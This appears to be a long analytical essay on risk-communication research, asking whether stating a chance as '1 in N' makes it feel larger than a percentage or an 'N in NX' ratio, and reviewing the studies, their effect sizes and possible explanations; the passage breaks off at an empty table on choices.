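Research on how clinicians judge psychiatric patients suggests that a ratio can seem more threatening than a percentage even when its numerator isn't 1. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital, and rated the patient's risk as low, medium or high. The researchers mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy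 of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied.

Clinicians judged a patient to be much riskier when they read that the chance of violence was "2 out of 10" than when they read "20%". Slovic and colleagues thought the ratio brought more frightening images to mind. But the ratio may also have changed the kind of claim. A follow-up, *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002), describes the two wordings as "20 out of 100 patients" and "20% likely", so only the ratio identified a group.

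In the follow-up survey, Monahan and colleagues asked 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work to make decisions about patients. The ratio and a vivid description of the violence each led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. This subgroup result is tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that every audience reacts as the first clinicians did.

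Slovic and colleagues found a matching pattern when clinicians estimated the chances themselves. On average, clinicians gave lower estimates when they answered with a ratio than with a percentage. But at any given number, such as 10 out of 100 or 10%, they were more likely to judge the patient dangerous if they had answered with the ratio. They also gave lower estimates when the answer scale had finer distinctions among small chances. This effect of the scale persisted when clinicians used ratios and when they were taught how to make such judgments.

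Freeman and colleagues saw the same pattern twenty years later. In experiment 4.1, participants read descriptions of five fictional people and estimated each one's chance of dying from COVID-19 after catching it. Estimates were highest when participants typed a percentage, lower when they typed a number out of 100, and lowest when they typed a number out of 1000. To express the same level of danger, people seem to need a higher percentage than a number out of 100. This fits the idea that each case in a ratio feels like more risk than a percentage point.

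Experiment 4.1 also helps with a weakness of the slider experiment. Freeman and colleagues worried that people who read percentages might have used the slider as a ruler, putting "12%" about 12 percent of the way along. That would have lowered the ratings for percentages without showing how large the chance felt. Consistent with this, ratings of the three lowest risks varied less in the percentage group. A fifth group read percentages and answered on an eleven-point scale instead, and their ratings differed significantly from the slider group's only at 20 percent. That check is not conclusive, since people can use eleven points as a ruler too. In experiment 4.1, people typed a number for a described person and used no slider, so this explanation cannot account for the results.

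An earlier survey in the same project, with 1,820 participants, better shows how people judge a single chance. In experiment 3.1, some participants used a visual scale to rate a 12 percent risk of death, shown as either a percentage or "120 out of 1000". The average rating was 43.3 for the ratio and 36.2 for the percentage, a gap of 0.35 standard deviations. If people had marked off 12 percent of the scale, the average for the percentage would have been much closer to 12. The ratio was also a little harder to understand. Worry differed by about 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

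Jie found a similar difference for a much smaller chance. People saw less COVID-19 risk in a decimal proportion, such as 0.0001, than in ratios or total case counts. But such a decimal is harder to read than "10 percent", so this is better evidence that the format affects how large a risk feels than that "1 in 10" feels larger than "10 percent".

Two reviews reach opposite conclusions. Schneider and colleagues tell communicators that people generally see percentages as less likely or risky than ratios. They cite only Freeman and colleagues for this, and the two papers share three authors. Their example compares "5%" with "1 in 20", which both changes the format and introduces a numerator of 1.

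In a 2025 review of health research, Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence that percentages and ratios such as "10 in 100" produce the same perceptions as "strong". Five of the six findings they base this on showed no significant difference. In the sixth, people perceived the probability as lower when it was given as a ratio, but the ratios appeared in running text and the percentages in a table, so the layout could be responsible. The reviewers extend their conclusion to feelings such as worry, although none of the six findings was about feelings.

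The review deserves weight because it draws on several research groups. However, an experiment needs about 130 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.35, and the reviewers did not pool the effects, though they considered sample size when scoring each finding. Their search ended in 2020, before Freeman and colleagues published. These results suggest that "10 in 100" feels either about the same as "10 percent" or somewhat larger, perhaps depending on the audience and the danger.

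### How large the gap is likely to be

Ancker and colleagues also give a "strong" grade to the claim that 1-in-X ratios raise both perceived probability and feelings such as concern, compared with other formats. Sixteen findings showed the effect and six did not. The example in their summary table compares "1 in 10" with "1%", an apparent misprint for "10%".

The grade is less decisive for percentages than it looks, because the reviewers grouped percentages and ratios together as the alternative to 1-in-X. Of the thirteen findings they list as the main support, ten come from the teams led by Pighin and Sirota, whose experiments mainly compared 1-in-X with ratios. Two more come from one paper that used percentages, but there the effect appeared only at some probability levels and after researchers had put people in certain emotional states.

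"Strong" also seems generous under the reviewers' own rules, which required high consistency for that grade and defined a mixture of significant and non-significant findings as moderate consistency. With sixteen findings against six, the rules would appear to give a grade of "moderate". But none of the six exceptions showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, and the direct comparisons by Oudhoff and Timmermans and by Freeman and colleagues both point the same way as the other sixteen.

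The exact wording within each format can also matter. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people perceived a higher probability from a ratio written as "1:X" than from "one in every X". In another, adding digits to a number made the chance seem larger, though not steadily with each digit, so changing "10 percent" to "10.3 percent" might make a risk feel larger. The reviewers consider the evidence on digits weak and the evidence on "1:X" insufficient.

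We can make a rough estimate of the gap for someone who sees only one version of a 10 percent chance. The difference between "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" is about 0.42 standard deviations, going by the 2014 meta-analysis. The difference between "10 in 100" and "10 percent" could be zero, as in the lottery experiment, or about 0.35, as in Freeman and colleagues' experiment with a single risk:

- lower estimate: 0.42 + 0 = 0.42
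- higher estimate: 0.42 + 0.35 = 0.77

Effects from separate experiments don't add up exactly, and each of these has its own margin of error. Adding them also assumes that people respond to a chance of extinction from AI much as they do to illness or a lottery. If those assumptions hold and ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of "1 in 10" would rate the chance higher than a random reader of "10 percent" 62 to 71 times in 100.

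## Does "1 in N" exaggerate a risk, and can the distortion be removed?

Someone who reads "1 in 10" will probably rate the chance higher than someone who reads "10 percent", but this could be because the 1-in-X format makes the chance feel too large or because the other formats make it feel too small. Pighin and colleagues said in 2011 that their experiments could not distinguish these possibilities, which made it hard to tell doctors which ratio to use. They suggested that when a patient's preferences are unclear, a doctor should be free to pick the format most likely to steer the patient towards well-being.

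The health researcher Brian Zikmund-Fisher called for doctors to stop using the 1-in-X format. Sirota and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this advice assumes the format distorts people's judgment. If people normally underestimate a risk, a format that raises their ratings could make those ratings more accurate. The question matters for medical communication because, in a survey they cite, 80 percent of family physicians preferred 1-in-X ratios for prenatal risks.

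### Comparing estimates with the stated chance

In the 2018 paper, researchers randomly assigned 975 online workers to one of five parallel experiments with different answer scales. Within each experiment, they randomly assigned people to one of two formats. Everyone judged the same four travel risks. Four of the experiments used numerical scales, so the researchers could measure how far each answer was from the chance in the scenario.

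| Imagined risk | Chance | 1-in-X | N-in-NX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in Sierra Leone | 1.2% | 1 in 83 | 2 in 166 |
| Malaria in Kenya | 7.7% | 1 in 13 | 7 in 91 |
| Flu in Norway | 14.3% | 1 in 7 | 10 in 70 |
| Lyme disease in Slovakia | 33.3% | 1 in 3 | 13 in 39 |

On the numerical scales, people who read 1-in-X ratios overestimated the chance by an average of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for people who read the equivalent N-in-NX ratios. The four chances average 14.1 percent, so the average estimates were about 20 percent and 18 percent.

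People overestimated the risks in both formats, so the N-in-NX ratios did not lead to underestimates. The 1-in-X format accounted for about 2.5 points of the 6-point error, and the rest also appeared with N-in-NX ratios.

Some overestimation is unsurprising for chances this small. Xing, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *Probability Range and Probability Distortion in a Gambling Task*, describe how adults making risky decisions tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If people underestimate an 80 percent chance, a format that raised their estimates would make them more accurate. But the 1-in-X format can't express chances between 50 and 100 percent when X is a whole number, so it is mostly used for smaller ones.

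The size of the extra error from the 1-in-X format is fairly uncertain. In a model that accounted for each person answering four questions, Sirota and colleagues estimated it at 2.2 points (p = 0.014), which implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 3.9 points. Clelland and Haigh found a much larger gap of almost ten points, so the 2018 figure may not hold for other groups of people.

The separate experiments were also weak. The table gives approximate effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics. Two experiments used a scale from 0 to 100, and the other two asked for a frequency on a scale from 0 to 286.

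| Scale | When people saw it | People | Approximate g | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | With the ratio | 199 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 0 to 286 | With the ratio | 190 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 100 | On the next page | 196 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0 to 286 | On the next page | 193 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Only one of the four results is significant, which is about what we would expect if the true effect were 0.19, the pooled estimate for these scales. An experiment of this size would then reach significance only about a quarter of the time. The case for a numerical error therefore depends on combining the experiments.

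### Could arithmetic or careless answers explain the gap?

Participants might have tried to convert the ratios into percentages and made mistakes. If so, the effect should have changed when Sirota and colleagues moved the scale to a later page to discourage arithmetic. It averaged about 0.25 in the two experiments with a delayed scale and 0.12 in the others. We would expect a larger effect with the delay if arithmetic hides part of it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

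People who said they had calculated an answer were no more or less accurate than the others and showed the same gap between the formats. Participants rated the two kinds of ratio equally difficult to place on the scale, at an average of 2.4 out of 5. Sirota and colleagues add that "10 in 70" should be harder to work out than "1 in 7", so failed arithmetic ought to have made the N-in-NX answers less accurate.

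Random mistakes could also cause the difference, and they are harder to rule out. No one can underestimate a 1.2 percent chance by more than 1.2 points, but a confused or inattentive person can overestimate it by almost 99. Random mistakes about small chances therefore raise the average, even if most people judge the chance correctly. Errors varied more for 1-in-X ratios, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points against 14.3, so the format may have badly confused a few people instead of slightly raising everyone's estimate. The researchers removed 28 people who said they had not paid full attention, which should have reduced this problem but would not have caught people who paid attention and still misread a ratio. Comparing median estimates would help, because a few extreme answers hardly change a median.

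### Accurate numbers and appropriate alarm

The 2018 results support calling the 1-in-X effect a bias when people are asked to estimate a number. They apply less directly to "1 in 10", which the researchers avoided because it is easy to convert. Someone who knows that "1 in 10" means 10 percent makes no numerical error, but the chance may still feel larger to them than if it were written as "10 percent".

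That feeling can't be checked against a correct value. How alarmed a person should be by a 10 percent chance depends on what might happen and what they could do about it. A person could correctly put a 10 percent chance of rain and a 10 percent chance of human extinction at the same point on a probability slider and still be far too calm about extinction. We can't tell from the experiments whether "1 in 10" makes people too worried about extinction or "10 percent" leaves them not worried enough.

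Pighin and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using a picture as the standard. In their final experiment, people who saw an icon array alongside the ratio gave average ratings of about 6 out of 11 for both "1 in 10" and "10 in 100". Without the picture, the average was 5.6 for "10 in 100" and 7.4 for "1 in 10". If people judge a chance best when they can see it, then the distortion comes from the 1-in-X format.

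The weak point is the assumption that the picture gives the right impression. Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that icon arrays make a chance seem smaller than percentages or ratios such as "4 in 100" do. They also report strong evidence that a number line with a logarithmic scale, showing other risks for comparison, makes a chance seem larger and more worrying than a 1-in-X ratio does. If we took the number line as the standard instead, the 1-in-X format would seem to understate the risk.

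Accuracy can also mean finding a number on a page or remembering it later. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) rates the evidence on this as mostly weak or insufficient. One experiment it describes found no difference in recall between pairs of 1-in-X ratios and pairs of ratios whose denominators were powers of ten. Some studies found that people did better with percentages than with ratios, one found the reverse and another found no difference. The clearest result comes from a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall got worse with each added decimal digit, up to three.

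### Are some people less susceptible?

Sirota and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less affected by the format. They asked participants three questions about how good they thought they were with numbers and gave them a short test of health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. The test had six questions about the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream, such as how many calories the tub contained.

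People who scored higher on either measure overestimated the risks less. Each extra point of self-rated numeracy, on a six-point scale, was associated with an error about 1.8 percentage points smaller. But the gap between the two formats did not vary significantly with either measure. The researchers concluded that numerate people make better estimates overall but are just as sensitive to the 1-in-X format as less numerate people.

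The data don't justify so strong a conclusion. The estimated change in the gap was 1.2 points for each point of numeracy, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 2.8. Since the whole gap was about 2 points, numeracy could matter a great deal or hardly at all. The sample also contained few people with poor health literacy (the average score was 5 out of 6). The 2014 meta-analysis gives the conclusion some further support, but the stronger effect among less educated pregnant women is evidence against it.

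The evidence about experts is even thinner. Pighin and colleagues found no gap among 56 Italian doctors, but that alone doesn't show that doctors are less susceptible than patients. Compared directly with the patients in the original malaria experiment, the doctors' gap differs by 0.7 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.6, so the doctors may have been less affected or equally affected.

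The doctors also rated both ratios higher than the patients rated either one. Daily use of such ratios may have made the doctors less sensitive to the format, but it did not make the risk seem smaller to them.

### Can an analogy or a picture remove the effect?

Doctors sometimes explain a risk by comparing it to drawing a ball from a jar. Pighin and colleagues tested this by adding the comparison to the malaria scenario, which they gave to 81 maternity patients. The patients were asked to imagine a jar in which the chance of drawing a red ball was the same as the chance of catching malaria. For "1 in 200", the jar held 1 red ball and 199 white ones, and for "5 in 1000", it held 5 red and 995 white.

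The analogy did not help. The average ratings were 3.7 and 3.1 out of 7, almost the same as in the original experiment, and the difference between them was significant. One likely reason is that the jar repeated the original numbers, so people still had to compare 1 with 200 or 5 with 1000.

Asking people to picture the numbers did not remove the effect either. In one of the experiments on Savadori and Pighin's poster, 126 people judged how common an infection was in a town. Some only read "1 in 50" or "20 in 1000". Others had to imagine a group of 50 people with 1 ill, or a group of 1000 with 20 ill. People still judged the infection more common in the 1-in-X version, and picturing the numbers did not significantly change the gap.

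Icon arrays have worked better. Pighin and colleagues gave 192 adults a scenario that stated a pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down syndrome as "1 in 10" or "10 in 100". Half also saw an icon array.

| | "1 in 10" | "10 in 100" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio alone | 7.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Ratio with icon array | 5.9 | 6.0 | −0.1 |

The gap was significant without the picture (1.8) but not with it (−0.1). That alone doesn't prove that the picture made the difference, which requires testing the interaction, or whether the first gap is reliably larger than the second. Pighin and colleagues found a significant interaction only with a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. With the two-tailed test they used elsewhere, p would be about 0.10.

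The published figures don't quite agree. With about 48 people in each group, the averages and standard deviations imply a stronger interaction than the researchers report, strong enough to pass a two-tailed test. Either way, the experiment was too small to show that the effect disappears. The interval for the gap with the picture runs from about −1.3 to 1.1 points. That just excludes an effect as large as the 2014 pooled estimate, which would be about 1.2 points here, but it does not exclude one half that size.

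Pighin and colleagues found a similar result when they added an icon array to a £1 lottery. The gap in ratings was 1.34 points among people who read only a description of the tickets, and 0.49 among new participants who also saw a picture of them. The fall of 0.85 is uncertain, with an interval from about −0.5 to 2.2. The researchers also ran the two studies at different times instead of randomly assigning people to see the picture or not.

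In both cases the icon array mainly lowered the ratings of the 1-in-X ratio, by 1.5 points for "1 in 10" and 1.1 for "1 in 20". It changed the ratings of the N-in-NX ratios by less than half a point. Pighin and colleagues suggest that an icon array makes people consider the winning tickets as well as the losing ones. Since 19 of the 20 tickets are winners, the chance of losing then looks low.

The wider literature shows the same pattern. Ancker and colleagues report moderate evidence that an icon array lowers ratings of 1-in-X ratios, and strong evidence that it does not change ratings of ratios such as "10 in 100". The moderate evidence comes from the 2011 experiment and two other findings, which showed the reduction only under certain conditions.

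The main exception is Oudhoff and Timmermans, who found that icon arrays did not weaken the 1-in-X effect, according to Pighin and colleagues. Their graphs did lower less numerate people's ratings, but the effect would remain if ratings fell equally in every format. The design may explain the different result, because each participant judged several lotteries, with and without graphs. Someone who had already rated a lottery without a graph might have tried to stay consistent when rating a similar one with a graph.

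Even if a picture corrects people's ratings, it may not correct their choices. In the £1 experiments, the format still affected choices when people saw the icon array.

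## Why would "1 in N" feel larger?

Psychologists have not settled on an explanation. The leading proposal is that people find a single case easier to imagine than ten or twenty, but the evidence for it is indirect. Any explanation also has to fit with ratio bias, the opposite tendency found in older experiments.

### The older results

In a 1992 version of the jelly-bean experiment, the psychologists Kirkpatrick and Epstein offered people a tray with 1 red bean among 10 and a tray with 10 among 100. *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012) reports that most people chose the larger tray, and that many would pay a small sum to choose for themselves instead of leaving the choice to chance.

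Denes-Raj and Epstein went further in 1994 by making the larger tray the worse bet. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) reports that 61 percent of people preferred a 9 in 100 chance of winning to a 1 in 10 chance, and 40 percent preferred a 7 in 100 chance.

Yamagishi found a similar pattern in 1997 when people judged causes of death. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 (12.86 percent) than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

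### Why denominator neglect predicts the opposite

Researchers usually explain these results by denominator neglect. A simple formula shows what the explanation implies:

felt size = top number ÷ (bottom number)^w

The weight w describes how much attention a person gives the denominator. When w = 1, the felt size matches the true proportion. When w is below 1, the person neglects the denominator, and "10 in 100" feels 10^(1−w) times as large as "1 in 10". With w = 0.9, that is about 1.26 times as large.

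Someone would prefer 9 in 100 to 1 in 10 if their w were below about 0.95, and 7 in 100 if it were below about 0.85. Yamagishi's result requires a w below about 0.86. The 1-in-X effect, however, requires a w above 1, because "10 in 100" has to feel smaller than "1 in 10". In 2011, Pighin and colleagues made the same point about their first experiment. If patients had neglected denominators, they would have rated "5 in 1000" above "1 in 200", but they rated it below.

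No single value of w fits both sets of results. Either the tasks lead people to pay attention to different numbers, or the 1-in-X effect has a different cause.

### Do the two effects belong to different tasks?

Ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect could be reconciled if ratio bias arises when people compare two ratios (joint evaluation) and the 1-in-X effect arises when they see only one (separate evaluation). Someone who reads only "1 in 10" has no other numerator to compare with the 1.

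The wording of the older experiments may also have encouraged ratio bias. Passerini and colleagues examined a story in which a man could enter either of two lotteries with equal chances. The original text told readers that they might feel one lottery was less likely to produce a winning number, even though they knew the proportions were identical. Of the 31 students who read a similar version and gave their view before learning the outcome, 10 favoured the lottery with larger numbers, 7 favoured the other and 14 had no preference.

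The researchers then removed the suggestive sentence, reworded the question and added a "no preference" option. Only 1 of 31 students showed ratio bias, and 28 had no preference. When they removed only the sentence, 5 of 46 showed the bias. When the wording is neutral, most people who compare two equal ratios seem to recognise that they are equal. This doesn't explain why people chose 9 in 100 over 1 in 10, because those chances differ.

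Other results fit the distinction between joint and separate evaluation less well. Yamagishi's participants judged the two versions in separate sessions a week apart. Pighin and colleagues reply that the participants read the denominator only at the start of each session and may have forgotten it by the time they gave their ratings.

A 1989 experiment by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland is harder to explain away. As Passerini and colleagues describe it, people read about a child who loves chocolate-chip cookies and takes one from a jar, supposedly without looking. Some read that the jar held 1 chocolate-chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones, and others that it held 10 and 190. Those who read about the single chocolate-chip cookie were more suspicious that the child had peeked, as if 1 in 20 were a smaller chance than 10 in 200.

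Each person in that experiment saw only one ratio, so separate evaluation does not always produce a 1-in-X effect. The question may also matter, because these people were judging an event that had already happened. Miller and colleagues argued that they considered how else it could have turned out. It is easier to imagine an honest child finding one of ten cookies by chance than finding the only one.

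### Safety in numbers

Other research found that people sometimes give the bottom number too much weight. In 1998 Yamaguchi asked Japanese students to imagine visiting a city where an infectious disease was present, either alone or in a group. Students thought they were less likely to catch the disease in larger groups, and the biggest drop came between travelling alone and travelling with nine others. Yamaguchi called this the group-diffusion effect and attributed it to a general rule that people are safer in larger groups.

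Yamaguchi's scenarios gave the size of the group but never the number who would fall ill, and most gave no probability either. Students therefore had to judge an unknown risk, which is a different task from reading "1 in 10". Pighin and colleagues nevertheless describe the scenarios as comparing 1 person in 10 with 10 in 100.

Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, proposed that people give more weight to whichever number stands out. They first repeated Yamaguchi's experiment with American students, stating the probability as 1 or 20 percent. Students still rated their chance of illness lower when more people had consumed the contaminated food or water.

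They then replaced the illness with a lottery that chose people at random to win or lose $50. If people feel protected by a group, they have no reason to expect a smaller chance of winning in a larger group. Ratings averaged over winning and losing fell as the number of players rose, but the typical student's ratings of winning barely changed (the median correlation with group size was −0.02, against −0.24 for losing). The experiment therefore does not rule out Yamaguchi's explanation.

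In the most informative experiment, 88 students read the percentage chance of illness in one of three versions:

- When the text also gave the number of people exposed, students rated the risk lower for larger groups.
- When it gave the number expected to fall ill but only said that "several" people were exposed, they rated the risk higher as that number grew.
- When it gave both numbers, group size had no detectable effect.

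This explains both ratio bias and group diffusion, but not the 1-in-X effect. "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" each show both numbers, so Price and Matthews would expect no difference between them.

Their experiments were not well suited to finding such an effect. Each student judged twelve situations in a row, including several with the same chance, and could have noticed the repetition. The test for group size also averaged the results for chances of 10 and 30 percent. Only the 10 percent items included a ratio with a numerator of 1, so an effect that depends on the 1 would have looked about half as large.

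Salience is also hard to control through wording. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, asked 48 people to judge causes of death described by deaths per day or per year. Most people saw more risk in the yearly figures, as denominator neglect predicts, but a substantial minority saw more in the daily ones. Putting "every day" at the start of the sentence instead of the end made no detectable difference.

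*Perception of Ratio Information When the Denominator Has More Relevance* (Rafieian and Aggarwal, 2020) offers another explanation based on group size. It suggests that a small denominator makes a danger feel close because it seems to take fewer cases for the danger to reach the reader. In one of the paper's six online studies, 403 people judged the infection rate of a disease that would infect either "1 in 5" or "20 in 100" people. The average rating was 5.58 out of 7 for "1 in 5" and 4.98 for "20 in 100", a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. That gap is close to the 2014 pooled estimate, and the study comes from outside the Trento and Essex groups.

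Rafieian and Aggarwal tested their explanation by asking participants how likely it was that someone they knew would become infected. They report that the answers helped account for the effect. But these answers are also probability judgments, so if "1 in 5" makes infection feel more likely for any reason, people will probably give a higher answer for their friends too. The correct answer is also close to certainty in both versions. If a person has twenty acquaintances who each face an independent 20 percent risk, the chance that at least one falls ill is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

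If small denominators explained the effect, "2 in 5" would feel larger than "40 in 100", but the small 2011 experiments on such pairs found almost no difference.

### A rough impression of the ratio

In Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people usually reason from the gist of information even when they can remember the exact numbers. The theory explains ratio bias well. A person comparing two trays may keep only the impression that one has more winning beans, partly because the winning beans are also part of the total and people find such overlapping groups confusing.

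To explain the 1-in-X effect, the theory would need a different gist. Perhaps "1 in 10" leaves the impression of one person out of a few, and "10 in 100" of some people out of a crowd. If so, the format should affect vague ratings more than numerical estimates. Sirota and colleagues' 2018 results show this pattern, though it could also arise because numerical scales have a correct answer.

The gist account doesn't specify in advance which gist people will form. "10 in 100" should feel larger if they compare top numbers, but smaller if they notice the size of the crowd. It will remain hard to test the account until researchers measure people's impressions separately, for example by asking them to describe the chance in their own words before rating it.

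### Does the format suggest something serious?

Oudhoff and Timmermans found the 1-in-X effect for lottery wins as well as for bad outcomes. This counts against one possible explanation, that people may have learned to associate the wording with bad news because many family physicians prefer 1-in-X ratios for prenatal risks. If that association caused the effect, the effect should be weak or absent for good outcomes.

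If people associate "1 in N" with serious danger, the format might also make the danger itself seem worse. In the first malaria experiment, however, the format barely changed how severe the disease seemed. Clelland and Haigh also found no clear difference between the effect for Ebola and the effect for Lyme disease. These results make it unlikely that an association with severe outcomes is the main explanation.

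### Empathy for one person

People sometimes respond more strongly to one person in need than to several. Pighin and colleagues cite research in which people donated less when a charity's appeal featured more than one recipient instead of just one. Similarly, "1 in 50" might feel larger than "20 in 1000" because it brings to mind one unlucky person rather than a crowd.

Savadori and Pighin tested empathy in the first four of their ten preregistered experiments and ease of imagination or recall in the other six. Nearly all the experiments compared "1 in 50" with "20 in 1000". In the table, "gap" means the difference in how likely people rated the event under the two formats.

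| Experiment | People | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 176 | Felt probability only | "1 in 50" felt larger |
| 1 | 185 | Empathy for the person who might fall ill | No difference between formats |
| 2 | 342 | Whether the disease threatened younger or older adults | No significant change in the gap |
| 3 | 140 | Writing a sentence about how the risk would feel | No significant change in the gap |
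| 4 | 144 | How empathetic each participant generally was | No significant change in the gap |
| 5 | 125 | COVID-19 or a little-known bacterial infection | No significant change in the gap |
| 6 | 126 | Instructions to picture the group | No significant change in the gap |
| 7 | 125 | Ease of picturing the ratio | "1 in 50" was easier |
| 8 | 128 | Ease of picturing "3 in 50" and "60 in 1000" | No difference |
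| 9 | 128 | Ease of thinking of real-life examples | "1 in 50" was easier |
| 10 | 177 | Time taken to give an example | No difference |

Experiment 1 is the most direct test of empathy. People rated how well statements such as "I have tender, concerned feelings for the individual" described their reaction, and their ratings were similar for the two formats. If empathy accounted for the whole effect, the formats would have to differ in empathy by at least as many standard deviations as in felt probability. An experiment with 185 people would detect a difference of 0.42 standard deviations about 80 percent of the time.

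The questionnaire may have hidden a difference in empathy between the two groups. Its statement about "the individual who might contract the disease" also prompts readers of "20 in 1000" to think of one person, which could have made them feel as much empathy as the other group.

Other experiments also count against empathy as the explanation. The malaria scenario described the reader's own trip, with no other victim to feel sorry for, and the lotteries involved tickets. Empathy might add to the effect when a risk concerns other people, but it can't explain the effect in these cases.

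### Ease of imagining a single case

Savadori and Pighin conclude that their results support the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If people can picture 1 person in 50 more easily than 20 in 1000, they might therefore judge the event more likely when it is described as 1 in 50. This would also explain why the effect appears for lottery wins, since a single winning ticket is as easy to imagine as a single patient.

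The availability account has to depend on how easily an example comes to mind, because the mere existence of an example would not explain the effect. Jie describes a related theory by Koehler and Macchi, who studied how people judge DNA evidence. People found a match less convincing when they could think of others who might match by coincidence. If 0.001 percent of people match, a town of 500 would be expected to contain no one else who does, while a population of 5 million would contain about 50. But once people had at least one example, having more made no difference. "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" both supply examples, so this theory predicts that they will feel the same.

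The strongest evidence for the ease explanation comes from experiments 7 to 9, in which only the ratio with a 1 on top had an advantage. Pighin and colleagues found the same pattern for felt probability in 2011.

However, these three experiments measured only how easy each format was to imagine. The poster reports no mediation test, which would be needed to check whether people who find the ratio easier to imagine also judge the event more likely, and whether this accounts for the gap between formats. People may find "1 in 50" easier simply because they hear such phrases more often, and that familiarity may not affect how large the chance feels.

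Experiment 10 also raises some doubt about the conclusion. When 177 people had to give a real-life example, those who read "1 in 50" were no faster than those who read "20 in 1000". The availability heuristic depends on how easy the task feels, so equal speed does not disprove it. Response times also include reading and typing, which could hide a small difference in recall. Oudhoff and Timmermans did find faster responses to the 1-in-X format, but their participants were judging lotteries, not searching for examples.

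### Why the failed attempts to change the effect are weak evidence

If "1 in N" feels larger because it is easier to imagine, then changing how easy it is to imagine should change the effect. Savadori and Pighin tested this in experiments 5 and 6 by varying how familiar the disease was and by asking some people to picture the group, but neither significantly changed the effect.

The experiments did not directly test the most plausible version of the explanation, so these results may be less damaging than they look. A familiar disease is easier to imagine whether the chance is "1 in 50" or "20 in 1000", so familiarity could raise both ratings without narrowing the gap between them. Instructions to picture the group may have had little effect on the difference in ease of imagining, because people still had to picture either 50 people or 1000. In experiment 7, placing the people in a room did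 not significantly change the difference either.

The experiments were also too small. Suppose a change removes the 1-in-X effect completely in half of the participants and leaves it intact in the other half. With N people split evenly among four groups, the expected test statistic for the change in the gap is roughly

expected test statistic = g × √N ÷ 4

With g = 0.42 and the 126 people in experiment 6, this gives 0.42 × 11.2 ÷ 4, or about 1.18. The result would reach significance only about 22 percent of the time, or about 39 percent even if the original effect were 0.6. The same problem weakens the evidence against empathy from experiments 2 and 3. Experiment 2, with 342 people, would have had about an even chance of detecting the complete removal of a 0.42 effect.

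Icon arrays seem to reduce the gap in ratings, as we might expect if a picture makes both ratios equally easy to imagine. But if ease of imagining explains the gap, the picture should mainly raise ratings of "10 in 100", the ratio that is harder to imagine. In the 2011 experiment, it mainly lowered ratings of "1 in 10" instead. A defender of the ease explanation could answer that the picture also makes the unaffected people easier to imagine, which would lower both ratings.

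The idea that people intuitively understand small numbers better has a deeper problem as an explanation, because it can support opposite results. Kirkpatrick and Epstein used it to explain ratio bias, arguing that people grasp that 1 in 10 is a poor chance, while 10 red beans seem plentiful. Pighin and colleagues (2023) cite the same idea as a possible reason why "1 in 20" feels larger, since a single losing ticket is easier to imagine. To be useful, the explanation must specify whether a clearer image of the ratio draws attention to the one person affected or to the nine who are not.

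### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would make a ratio harder to picture without adding information about the chance. Researchers could ask half the participants to remember a complicated pattern of dots while reading the ratio, and the other half to remember an equally difficult string of letters. The dots should interfere with mental images more than the letters do. Within each half, separate groups would read "1 in 50", "2 in 100" or "20 in 1000" and rate how large the chance feels.

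The explanations make different predictions:

- If the effect comes from picturing a single case, remembering the dots should shrink the gap between "1 in 50" and "20 in 1000" more than remembering the letters does.
- If it comes from small denominators, "2 in 100" should also feel larger than "20 in 1000", and the dots should make little difference.
- If it comes from the familiarity of the phrase "1 in", only "1 in 50" should stand out, again with little difference between dots and letters.

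About 180 people in each of the six groups, or nearly 1,100 in total, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the complete removal of a 0.42 effect. Detecting a partial reduction would require more people. The researchers would also need a separate group to confirm that the dots reduce how much easier "1 in 50" is to picture than the equivalent percentage. Without that check, an unchanged gap in felt risk could mean either that ease of picturing doesn't matter or that the dots didn't change it.

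## Does the format change what people choose?

The 1-in-X format made people somewhat more likely to avoid a risk in most of the experiments that tested its effect on choices. In three experiments on imagined health decisions, about 7 more people in every 100 avoided the risk when they saw it as 1-in-X than when they saw it as an N-in-NX ratio. In a set of lotteries with small but real stakes, the difference averaged 13 in every 100.

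### Cancelling a trip or refusing a drug

In 2018, Sirota and colleagues found that the format had a small effect on how likely people said they were to cancel a trip, but this result is hard to interpret. Everyone had just rated the chance of falling ill, which could have influenced their answers about cancelling. They also answered on a six-point scale, whereas a real traveller has to either go or stay at home.

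Sirota and Juanchich dealt with both problems in 2019 by asking for a yes or no and, in their first two experiments, randomising whether people decided or rated the chance first. The first experiment used the trip to Kenya. In the other two, participants imagined having painful joint inflammation that they could not treat with ibuprofen. Their doctor suggested prednisolone, a steroid that might cause depression or hallucinations. The researchers adapted the text from real patient information. The National Health Service website gave the risk as "1 in 20" and the drug's leaflet as "5 in 100".

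| Decision | People | Avoided the risk, N-in-NX | Avoided the risk, 1-in-X | Odds ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
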